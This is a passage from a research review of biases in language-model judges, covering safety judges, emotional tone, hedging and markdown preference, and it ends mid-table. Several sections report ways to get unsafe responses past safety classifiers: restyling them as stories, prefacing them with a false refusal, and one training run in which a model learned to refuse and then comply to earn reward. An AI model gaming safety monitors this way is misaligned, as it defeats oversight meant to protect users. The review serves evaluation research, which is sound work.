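Pasch did not classify the requests, so it is unclear whether the judges made mistakes. Some requests would have deserved a refusal, but others were probably harmless, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the judges favour refusals only when the request is dangerous, they are applying a stricter standard than the users. If they also favour refusals of harmless requests, they are wrong by either standard. Sorting the 2,655 ethical refusals by type of request would help show which explanation is right.

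Users also care about how a model refuses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, review earlier experiments in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than those that gave a reason or suggested an alternative. People also disliked flat refusals more than responses that gave safe general information but withheld the dangerous details. A judge comparing two equally safe refusals for helpfulness therefore has good reason to prefer one of them.

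### Neutral restyling and single-response labels

Surface features can also influence a judge that labels one response at a time. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a case with unedited responses. Two models refused an English request for tactics to run a deepfake advertising campaign with a brand's spokesperson without permission, but answered when the prompt was in Telugu. One of them gave a step-by-step procedure that ended with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted this response and cited the ethics section as a reason. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, and the judge's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict.

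Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured the effect of style more systematically. They took 100 responses from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Human annotators had labelled 50 of these responses unsafe and 50 safe. A language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story, with instructions to keep the meaning, keywords and information. Four openly available safety judges then labelled each version.

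The main measure was the false negative rate, the share of unsafe responses that a judge labels safe. With 50 unsafe responses, each one the judge misses adds 0.02 to the rate. The table converts the published rates into numbers of missed responses.

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
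| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The HarmBench classifier changed the most, missing 12 more unsafe responses when they were written as stories. Its false negative rate rose by 0.24, from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma's rose by 0.20 and WildGuard's by 0.10. (Eiras and colleagues give WildGuard's increase as 0.12 in their text, but that is its final rate.) Bulleted lists made almost no difference.

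The same three judges also wrongly flagged fewer safe responses when the responses were rewritten as stories. The HarmBench classifier went from 11 false alarms to 7. The story format seems to have made these judges more lenient rather than more erratic. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.08 because the two kinds of error moved in opposite directions, so accuracy understates the change. LLaMA Guard became slightly stricter, with three more false alarms.

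To check that the rewriting had not changed the correct labels, the researchers collected new human labels for the rewritten responses. These matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases. The Cohere study has weaker evidence on this point because it reported no human judgments of its edited responses. However, the new labels seem to come from a single annotator, and labeling responses only as safe or unsafe cannot show whether a response became less dangerous while remaining unsafe.

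The published example suggests that this may have happened. The original response lists ways for terrorists to infiltrate a government agency. The rewritten version mentions the same methods but describes them as the work of sinister figures in the shadows, so it reads more like a warning than a set of instructions. A judge that looks for usable instructions might reasonably find it less clearly unsafe, though the annotator still considered it unsafe.

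Eiras and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks on the judges, some of which had much larger effects than restyling.

### Added claims and the judge Jev

A more recent test found much less sensitivity to added text. Jev is a commercial judge that returns only the probability that the answer to a fixed question is yes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) examined whether these probabilities could serve as a reward for training other models to be safe. They also tested harmful responses that ended with an added opinion, appeal to authority or claim that the response was safe.

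The additions changed at most 1.7% of the "harmful" verdicts. None of the confident verdicts changed (those where Jev gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.93). Lee and colleagues report 801 responses, three times the 267 harmful responses in their test set, so each response probably appeared once with each addition.

Lee and colleagues did not test apologies, so their result doesn't show that Jev would ignore one. They also instructed Jev to judge the content and disregard any claims a response makes about its own safety. Zhou and colleagues found that a similar instruction greatly reduced the effect of false refusals on GPT-4o mini. Jev's stability may therefore be due as much to the wording of the question as to the model.

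A stable judge can still be inaccurate. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) as safe in their original form, and it never confidently flagged a harmless response. All its confident errors therefore went in one direction, and edits that leave the verdict unchanged would not reveal this.

The training experiments by Lee and colleagues provide evidence about false refusals that no researcher inserted. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned by trial and error to produce responses that WildGuard scored highly. The researchers then used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to look for harmful responses that WildGuard had confidently passed. In one of two runs, such responses rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of the responses to harmful prompts. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

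This is the same pattern as in the chemtrails example, but here it emerged because it earned a good score. The evidence is tentative. The increase in the other run was smaller and not statistically significant, and no human checked the responses. Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier, labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so either it shares WildGuard's weakness or gpt-oss-120b was too strict. The StrongREJECT benchmark somewhat supports the first explanation, because its grader scored the trained model as more harmful than the original in both runs.

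### Rewording the judge's instructions

The wording of the judge's prompt can also change a safety result, even when the responses stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected responses from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label every response under 12 different judge prompts.

All the prompts defined harm as specific information that someone could use to carry out the harmful act. Half told the judge to examine each claim separately, and half asked for one overall assessment. Half also described the judge as a safety expert, while the others used neutral language. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of the four combinations.

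DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. The prompts that produced these two rates differed in structure and framing as well as wording. Among prompts that differed only in wording, the largest change was still 20.1 points, also for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 prompts and never exceeded 5.2%.

Using the same prompt for every model does not remove the problem, because changing the prompt affects the models' harmful rates so differently. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 10 points higher than GPT-4.1's under the prompt most lenient to DeepSeek V3, and 32 points higher under the strictest. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every prompt, but models with similar rates sometimes changed places. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked as safer than GLM-5 under some prompts and less safe under others.

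Most of the disagreement concerned copyright requests, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. It varied by 5.4 points for misinformation and by less for every other category, including 4.3 points for chemical and biological weapons. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so their variation alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. People also disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful, and the definition in the prompts does not settle this.

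Zhang collected no human labels, so the experiment does not show which prompt gives the right answer, but it does limit how far other results generalise. The Cohere study gave its judges a single instruction, and a different instruction might have raised or lowered its apology scores.

### Newer models apologise less

Apologies are also becoming less common in refusals. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 models and collected 3,200 responses. Four of the 16 are reasoning modes of models also tested in standard mode. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to label whether each response was a refusal and which features the refusal contained. On 77 refusals that two researchers had also labelled, its labels for apologies matched theirs 97% of the time.

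Li and colleagues defined apologies broadly, including expressions of regret such as "unfortunately". The table shows how often each model's refusals contained an apology and how often they said the request was wrong, for example unethical or illegal.

| Model | Refusals out of 200 | Apologises | Says the request is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 157 | 94% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 176 | 40% | 55% |
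| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 4% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 169 | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 159 | 0% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 1% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 110 | 4% | 91% |
| Grok 4.20 | 141 | 25% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 0% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 154 | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 136 | 14% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 126 | 61% | 72% |

The reasoning modes differed from the standard modes by no more than three points in how often they apologised.

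Among the OpenAI models, the share of refusals containing an apology fell from 94% for GPT-4o to 4% for GPT-5.3. Among the Anthropic models, it fell from 40% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 3, an older model, apologised in more than 90% of its refusals. Li and colleagues do not know whether the companies intended this change or whether it is a side effect of other training goals.

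The trend does not hold for every developer. The two Llama 3.1 models, among the older ones in the study, never apologised, while the newer Qwen3-32B apologised in 61% of its refusals. Size does not reliably predict apologies either, since the smaller Qwen3 model apologised much less than the larger one but the two Llama models did not differ.

GPT-4o usually refused without giving a reason, and 72% of its unexplained refusals used exactly the same words: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." GPT-5.3 gave an ethical reason in 87% of its refusals and offered to help with something else in 85%.

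Apologies and expressions of sympathy were most common in refusals about suicide and self-harm, where a cold reply could hurt someone in distress. About 40% of these refusals also described the request as wrong, which Li and colleagues think could make users feel ashamed. They did not test how users reacted, but if tone affects a vulnerable person's wellbeing, a safety judge could have a legitimate reason to consider it in this category.

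### Which models would an apology-favouring judge mark down?

No study has compared these models using a judge known to favour apologies. Based on the published rates, such a judge would probably put GPT-5.3, the Claude 4.6 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Llama 3.1 models at a disadvantage, and favour GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, Qwen3-32B.

The clearest case is the comparison of GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's standard refusal is "I can't assist with that request", which is GPT-4o's standard refusal without the first two words. When both models refuse like this, their responses form an almost perfect counterfactual pair. The judge should rate them as tied on safety, but it would tend to choose GPT-4o.

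The formula from the previous section gives a rough size for the effect. GPT-4o apologised while refusing in about 74% of its 200 responses, and GPT-5.3 in about 3.5%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, where an apology on every response was worth 15 points, GPT-4o's win rate over GPT-5.3 would rise by

15 × (0.74 − 0.035) ≈ 10.6 points

The newer model would therefore look less safe than it is, relative to the older one. The earlier caveats about the formula and older judges also apply here. A brief "I'm sorry" may well have less effect than the longer sentence in the Cohere study.

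Apologies can also favour a model that complies with more harmful requests. Qwen3-32B answered 35.5% of the prompts fully or in part, compared with 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen3-32B apologised in about 38% of its responses, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. By the same formula, apologies would add nearly 6 points to Qwen3-32B's win rate and hide part of the difference in safety.

A preference for moral reasons would have the opposite effect. Pasch's judges were lenient towards refusals that cited ethical concerns, and GPT-5.3 produces such refusals much more often than GPT-4o. A judge that prefers both apologies and moral reasons might favour either model, depending on which preference is stronger. Researchers could measure this by adding an apology to one copy of a plain refusal, a moral reason to another and both to a third, then asking the judge which is safest.

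## Emotional tone and hedging: the CALM tests of 2024 and their repetition in 2026

CALM, a set of automated tests introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), covers twelve possible biases in LLM judges, including one related to emotional tone. Most of the tests make one change, such as reordering the answers, adding an invented citation or claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer, and then check whether the verdict changes. In the sentiment test, a language model rewrites one of the two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

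### How the sentiment test works

The questions come from GSM8K and MATH, two collections of maths problems, and ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions. GPT-4 Turbo used the official solution to each question to write two answers. Both had to be correct, complete and about equally long, but one had to be less clear and less coherent. In one example, a magazine costs half as much as a $4 book, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine. The better answer explains the calculation in plain sentences. The worse one reaches the same result in slang ("the pen's a dollar, dude").

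GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the answers in the four tones, with instructions to keep the length, content and conclusion the same. One angry version includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" but still shows every step of the calculation.

The judge has to pick one answer and cannot declare a tie. Its instruction lists the same six criteria that Zheng and colleagues used, including helpfulness and accuracy, and tells it to ignore the order and length of the answers. The instruction doesn't mention tone.

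### Results for the judges of 2024

Ye and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after an answer is altered. When the better answer was rewritten in a sad, angry or fearful tone, five of the judges had rates of only 24% to 38%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was about 65%. A cheerful tone had less effect, with rates of 61% to 80%.

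When the worse answer became emotional, the judges kept 87% to 99% of their verdicts. The results differ from those for the better answer because the judges penalised emotional text, and a penalty can reverse a verdict only if it falls on the winning answer. Averaging the two cases hides this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall robustness rate of 66%, for example, combines about 35% for rewrites of the better answer with 97% for rewrites of the worse one.

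### Separating the effect of tone from chance

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) repeated nine of the CALM tests and added three new ones. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o again, along with five LLM judges from 2026. It also tested eight typed decision models, which receive a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Jev, the safety judge from the previous section, is one of these models.

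Lukassen and colleagues used the original emotional rewrites, which exist for 150 questions. In CALM's data, the better answer always came first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have looked accurate. They therefore put the better answer second in half of the pairs.

The robustness rate has a weakness, because a judge may also change its verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues correct for this with the consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt does not change:

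E = consistency rate − robustness rate

If a judge evaluates 100 unchanged prompts twice and gives the same verdict on 90 of them, its consistency rate is 0.90. If 74 of its verdicts match the original ones after a change of tone, its robustness rate is 0.74. E is then 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16, or 16 changed verdicts per 100 beyond those due to chance.

This figure, E, can be too low, because chance sometimes undoes the effect of the tone. In the example, the tone may really have reversed 20 of the 100 verdicts. If chance changes one verdict in ten, it reverses 2 of those 20 again and changes 8 of the other 80. The researchers would see 18 + 8 = 26 changes, subtract the 10 they expect from chance and get 16. E cannot be too high, as long as chance changes verdicts equally often with and without the new tone.

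Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for E lies above 0.05. GPT-6.1 Sol's result for sentiment, 38 changed verdicts per 100 with an interval of 35 to 41, meets this rule. Qwen3.8-27B changed 12 verdicts per 100 when the worse answer gained an invented citation, but the interval ran from 4 to 19, so this result counts as unclear. The rule also excludes tiny effects that are statistically significant. Excluding one test where the verdict should change, 81 of the 88 results for typed decision models were significant, but only 43 counted as biases.

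### Sentiment in the judges of 2026

All five LLM judges from 2026 had a sentiment bias. The table shows E for all rewrites combined, with its confidence interval, followed by accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that favored the better answer.

| Judge | E per 100 verdicts | Accuracy, original answers | Accuracy, better answer emotional | Accuracy, worse answer emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
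| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 (14–21) | 87% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 30 (27–33) | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 (35–41) | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 (26–31) | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (28–33) | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 (32–37) | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 (32–38) | 97% | 27% | 99% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell the most, from 94% to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the least affected of the newer judges, but it still chose the worse answer more than half the time when the better one was emotional. For most judges, E is only about half the drop in accuracy, because half of the prompts made the worse answer emotional instead, which changed very few verdicts.

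Because all five newer judges share this bias, a jury of them would probably do little to correct it.

The published results by tone combine the judges in each group. This table shows how often the judges kept their verdict when the tone of the better answer changed, as a median with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

| Tone of the better answer | Five LLM judges from 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
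|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 56% (45–70%) | 67% (49–81%) |
| Sad | 25% (21–47%) | 31% (4–49%) |
| Angry | 20% (9–23%) | 38% (21–66%) |
| Fearful | 24% (17–41%) | 27% (7–36%) |

Anger had the strongest effect on the LLM judges, and fear had the strongest effect on the typed decision models. When the worse answer changed tone, the median rate was 98% or 99% for every tone in both groups.

The results for the two older judges closely match those from 2024. GPT-4o's overall robustness rate was 70% in 2024 and 69% in 2026, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 80% and 81%. The newer judges are no better than GPT-4o by this measure, but they have improved in other ways. For example, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any judge from 2026.

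Two other cues lowered the accuracy of all five newer judges. Adding redundant padding to the better answer reduced their median accuracy from 97% to 85%. In a separate set of questions, adding an invented citation to the better answer reduced it from 67% to 31%. Most of the safety judges in the Cohere study also penalized an invented source. Penalizing the citations may be reasonable, because some are absurd, such as one that credits Nelson Mandela with a remark about the last step in a bird's development.

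GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might change their results.

### Confident reversals in typed decision models

Typed decision models are attractive as judges because they are cheap. Lukassen and colleagues found that a typical LLM judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict. Six of the eight typed decision models also repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one of the two sets of questions.

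Despite this consistency, tone affects their judgments. Their median accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone. Kev 4B fell furthest, from 99% to 22%, and Jev fell from 100% to 27%. Solar Decide did best but fell from 96% to 49%.

Most typed decision models are language models that developers have retrained to return probabilities. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both based on Qwen3.8-27B, so comparing them with it shows what the retraining may change. When the better answer was emotional, their accuracy was 41% and 42%, compared with 27% for Qwen3.8-27B as an ordinary judge. The retraining doesn't seem to have made the sentiment bias worse. However, both models changed their verdicts to follow a claimed majority much more often than Qwen did, in 26 and 27 cases per 100 compared with 6.

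A typed decision model's probability can usually help identify unreliable verdicts. Cues other than sentiment and citations on the better answer reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, an emotional tone on the better answer reversed about half of the verdicts above 0.9, so sending only uncertain verdicts to a second judge would miss many of these reversals.

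### Is an angry answer a worse answer?

Both answers to each question are supposed to be correct, so the judges did not start choosing wrong answers when their accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The test compares two styles of writing and counts the clearer answer as better. Once that answer becomes rude, the judge has to choose between a clear but unpleasant explanation and a muddled but polite one. A judge of helpfulness could reasonably prefer either.

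Ye and colleagues publish a case in which the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives tone as the reason for its choice. The question was whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page between "lever" and "litter". Claude first preferred the plain answer to a chatty one. After the plain answer was rewritten in an angry tone, Claude still described it as more direct and technically precise, but chose the chatty answer because the confrontational tone might put users off. Many people would probably accept that reason.

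The same case has a more serious problem. The supposedly better answer places "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". The conclusion that the word is not on the page is still right, but Claude called the answer accurate both times.

Rudeness cannot explain all the results, however. A sad or fearful explanation of a maths problem is strange, but it does not insult the reader. Even a cheerful tone made the typical LLM judge from 2026 change 44% of its verdicts.

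The typed decision models provide another reason to doubt that the judges were only penalising bad manners. In one version of the experiment, Lukassen and colleagues asked them a separate question about each of the six criteria. An emotional tone lowered an answer's probability of winning on helpfulness by 0.26 on average, and on accuracy by 0.25. The rewrites were supposed to leave the facts unchanged, so tone should not have affected the accuracy judgments. However, the models had to choose between two equally accurate answers, and a slight general bias against one of them may be enough to decide such a choice.

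Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may also have made some answers less clear. They note that the prompt explained 90% of the variation in whether an LLM judge changed its verdict, and suggest that some rewrites may have altered more than the tone. A simpler explanation probably accounts for much of the 90%. The prompt also determined which answer was emotional, and rewriting the worse answer had almost no effect.

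There is good evidence that language-model judges penalise emotional writing. This is an error if the criterion is only whether an answer is correct, but there is weaker evidence that it is an error when the criterion is general helpfulness. Human judgments of the same pairs would help settle that question, but neither study collected them. A copy test would also show how consistently the judges penalise the tone itself.

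### Hedging and correct answers

A fearful answer often sounds unsure, so judges may be penalizing it partly for uncertainty rather than fear. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests the effect of uncertainty separately, with a benchmark called EMBER. Its questions have known correct answers, which makes the judges' errors easier to identify than in CALM.

The researchers took common expressions of confidence and doubt, such as "I am confident that" and "I'm not sure, but", from the outputs of language models. They used GPT-4o to insert these into existing answers, and human annotators edited the results to sound natural. The benchmark has two parts. In the first, with 2,000 items, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and one response, and decides whether the response is correct. In the second, with 823 items, it chooses between a correct and an incorrect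 response, and receives each pair in both orders.

The five judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. The table shows how often the Llama judges correctly assessed 1,000 answers by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct.

| Judge | GPT-4's answer | No added expression | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Correct | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Incorrect | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
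| Llama 3 70B | Correct | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Incorrect | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

Hedging made Llama 3 8B reject more than half of the correct answers, even though it had the reference answer. It also rejected more of the incorrect answers, but only because it rejected hedged answers more often whether or not they were correct. The larger model was much more stable, and its accuracy on correct answers fell by only 3 points.

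Across the whole benchmark, most judges disliked expressions of both confidence and doubt, and disliked doubt more. All five judges were sensitive to both, though larger models were less so. When the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's responses and compared them with a weaker model's, more than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to the weaker model.

Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct, regardless of how confident it sounded. EMBER is therefore better evidence of an error than the sentiment test, which has no human comparison. But some of the hedges change more than tone. The opening "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" is a claim about the answer itself, much like the false refusals that misled safety judges. A judge might take it to mean that the response does not answer the question.

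A judge that penalises doubt is a particular problem for developers who want their models to admit uncertainty. If they use it to compare models, a model can lose for saying "I'm not sure" even when its answer is right. EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the penalty may be larger or smaller today. JudgeBiasBench, covered in a later section, also tests assertive and emotional wording.

### Smaller penalties when judges score one answer

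In pairwise comparisons, a change of tone can reverse most verdicts. Judges that score one answer at a time seem to be less affected by tone. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score answers from 1 to 10. For each of 50 questions, the judges scored a clean answer and 11 altered versions, one of which had a different emotional tone.

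Almost all altered versions received lower average scores than the clean answers, but the size of the penalty varied greatly. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average fell from 9.12 to 4.00 when an answer contained a factual error and to 3.94 when it cited an irrelevant or false authority, but only to 8.78 when it was wordy. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, factual errors lowered the average from 9.20 to 3.38. Gao and colleagues group emotional tone with wordiness and other features of style, which the judges generally penalised less than features such as false authority.

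They interpret this as a sign that good judges are robust, since the altered answers did not gain from the changes. This eases the concern that a model could raise its score with empty style, but a judge that penalizes correct answers for sounding emotional is still biased.

The scores are hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the altered answers. GPT-4o wrote the alterations, and the researchers kept a version only if GPT-4o, as a judge, gave it at least 9 points. It is unclear how the same judge could then give the versions with factual errors an average of 4.00, unless it used a different prompt or its scores were very unstable. The selection would also tend to remove the versions that a judge disliked most.

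Gao and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on small sets of clean or altered answers. Whether the altered answers produced a worse model depended on the judge, although the researchers report that they consistently did. GPT-4o scored the models trained on clean answers higher, at 8.83 to 8.86 compared with 8.26 to 8.46. JudgeLM, an open model for judging, scored the models trained on altered answers higher at every training size. When the researchers mixed 50 clean or altered answers with 1,000 ordinary training examples, both judges scored the models trained on altered answers slightly higher.

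The modest penalties in single scores are compatible with the large effects in pairwise comparisons. Suppose a judge would give one answer 9.1 points and the other 8.9. If an emotional tone lowers the first score by 0.3 points, to 8.8, that answer loses the comparison. If most pairs are this close, the same penalty can reverse most of the verdicts.

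## Markdown against plain prose, and nine ways of running the judge

Unlike an emotional rewrite, a change of format can leave almost all of an answer's words in place. In a single-author paper, Soumik measured how strongly five judges prefer markdown to plain prose, and compared nine ways of running a judge to see which brought its verdicts closer to human labels. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025 and later revised the paper, adding test pairs and changing several results.

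### The preference for markdown

The test uses 50 questions, ten from each of five topics. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose, so the right verdict is a tie. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, giving 100 verdicts per judge. The table shows the bias score, the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Facts | Following instructions | Creative writing |
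|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

If Gemini 2.5 Pro never declared a tie, its score of +0.76 means it picked markdown 88 times and prose 12 times. Claude Sonnet 4 picked markdown every time on maths and factual questions but showed no preference in creative writing.

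Soumik suggests that headings, lists and code blocks are more useful in technical answers than in stories, so the judges may partly be rewarding a real advantage. This explanation fits the Gemini models and Claude well, but fits Llama less well because its preference was weaker in maths than in following instructions. But each topic has only ten questions, so small differences between topics mean little.

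The two Gemini judges had the strongest preference, and a Gemini model wrote the pairs. The markdown version may be closer to how Gemini models normally write, and the prose version may read as forced. A simple preference for their own family's writing cannot explain the result, because the same model wrote both versions.

In the first version of the paper, the markdown answer always came first, and scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Adding the reversed pairs lowered the range to 0.10 to 0.76. If Llama scored at least 0.76 with markdown first, its average of 0.40 implies a score of 0.04 or less with markdown second. Position bias therefore probably caused some of the original effect, although Soumik had measured a position bias of at most 0.04 on identical responses. As in the Cohere study, a test on identical texts poorly predicted how much order matters when the texts differ.

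### Length, and sixteen faulty pairs

The results for length are more mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers with filler, from an average of 64 words to 178. In the revised paper, Llama (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer answer. GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). The first version of the paper reported that all five judges preferred the shorter answer, with scores from −0.20 for Llama to −0.76 for Claude.

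The conflict probably comes from a fault in the data. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. The paper's first version seems to have counted it as the longer one anyway, while the revised version uses actual length.

Comparing the two sets of scores makes it possible to estimate what happened in the other 34 pairs. Let x be the judge's net number of picks for the expanded answer in those 34 pairs, and y the same number in the 16 faulty ones. For Llama,

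x + y = 50 × (−0.20) = −10

x − y = 50 × 0.44 = 22

so x = 6 and y = −16. Llama therefore picked the original answer in all 16 faulty pairs. In the 34 pairs with real padding, its preference for length was only 6/34, or +0.18. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was +0.12 and Claude's was −0.65, and both also picked the original in all 16 faulty pairs.

This assumes that the judges' verdicts were the same in both versions. If so, most of Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent preference for longer answers comes from pairs in which the shorter answer may have been incomplete, and Claude's dislike of padding is much stronger than the revised score suggests.

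*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* describes a similar fault in more detail. A setting that limited the length of the judges' replies also cut off many of the wrong answers in the test set after a few words. One judge then appeared to be 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items but disappeared once the setting was corrected. The fault also distorted the measured preference for markdown, and in one case reversed it. Reading the generated answers revealed the fault, which statistical checks missed. The paper recommends reading 15 to 20 answers per condition before calculating anything.

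Soumik also tested whether judges recognise when a longer answer is better. In 25 further pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. The judges picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that always picks the longer answer would also score 100%, so this result is informative only for judges that don't favour padding. Claude is the best example, since it picked all 25 complete answers and tended to reject filler.

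### How much the human check can support

People also reward formatting to some extent, including voters on a French comparison site studied in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). The table gives the full results of Soumik's human check, in which two annotators chose the version in each of 30 pairs that they would rather read and use.

| | Markdown | Prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 57% | 43% | 0% |
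| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

The two annotators were Soumik and a volunteer. Soumik excluded a third person, who had chosen "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. One of the remaining two picked markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

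Even if the true rate for readers were 70%, the top of Soumik's margin of error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would be 27 points higher. The evidence is reasonably good for both Gemini models and weaker for Claude.

Llama is harder to assess. Its markdown rate is only 17 points above the annotators' rate, which understates the difference because Llama often declared a tie and picked prose only once. Its net preference for markdown was +0.70, against +0.14 for the annotators. But the judges seem to have seen the markdown version first in all 30 pairs, while the annotators saw the two versions in random order. Across both orders and all 50 questions, Llama's net preference was +0.40, which is not clearly different from the annotators' given such small samples.

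The annotators and the judges also received the text in different forms. The annotators saw rendered headings, bullets and bold type. Soumik writes that this matched what the judges saw, but a language model that receives text through an ordinary interface gets raw asterisks and hash signs. The human result shows how much readers like rendered formatting, which is the right standard for a chatbot that displays it but not for one that shows the symbols.

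A larger check needs more annotators and a test that can show equivalence, and *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) comes closer to this. Three annotators rated 250 pairs in which the body of the answer was identical and only fixed added text differed, on a scale where 3 means equally good and 5 means much better. The average ratings stayed within the 0.3-point margin that the researchers had set in advance for calling two versions equivalent. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which can happen just because a sample is small. However, the check concerned added text, so it does not show that readers are indifferent to markdown.

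Judges can also be far more uniform than readers when comparing whole stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The researchers link the judge's preference partly to surface style. But the stories also differed in content, so we can't attribute the whole gap to style as confidently as we could with a counterfactual pair.

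### Four corrections and their effect on agreement

Soumik then tested whether a different procedure could improve the judges. The full comparison on MT-Bench covers the ordinary method and four alternatives:

- Position swapping has the judge evaluate each pair in both orders.
- A scoring rubric tells the judge in more detail what to reward.
- Step-by-step reasoning requires the judge to write out its analysis before the verdict.
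- The combined strategy uses several corrections together, at two or more times the ordinary budget.

The judges evaluated 400 pairs with human labels, and a verdict counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, including ties. The next table shows how many verdicts each correction fixed and how many it made wrong.

| Judge | Correction | Fixed | Spoiled | Gain in agreement | p-value |
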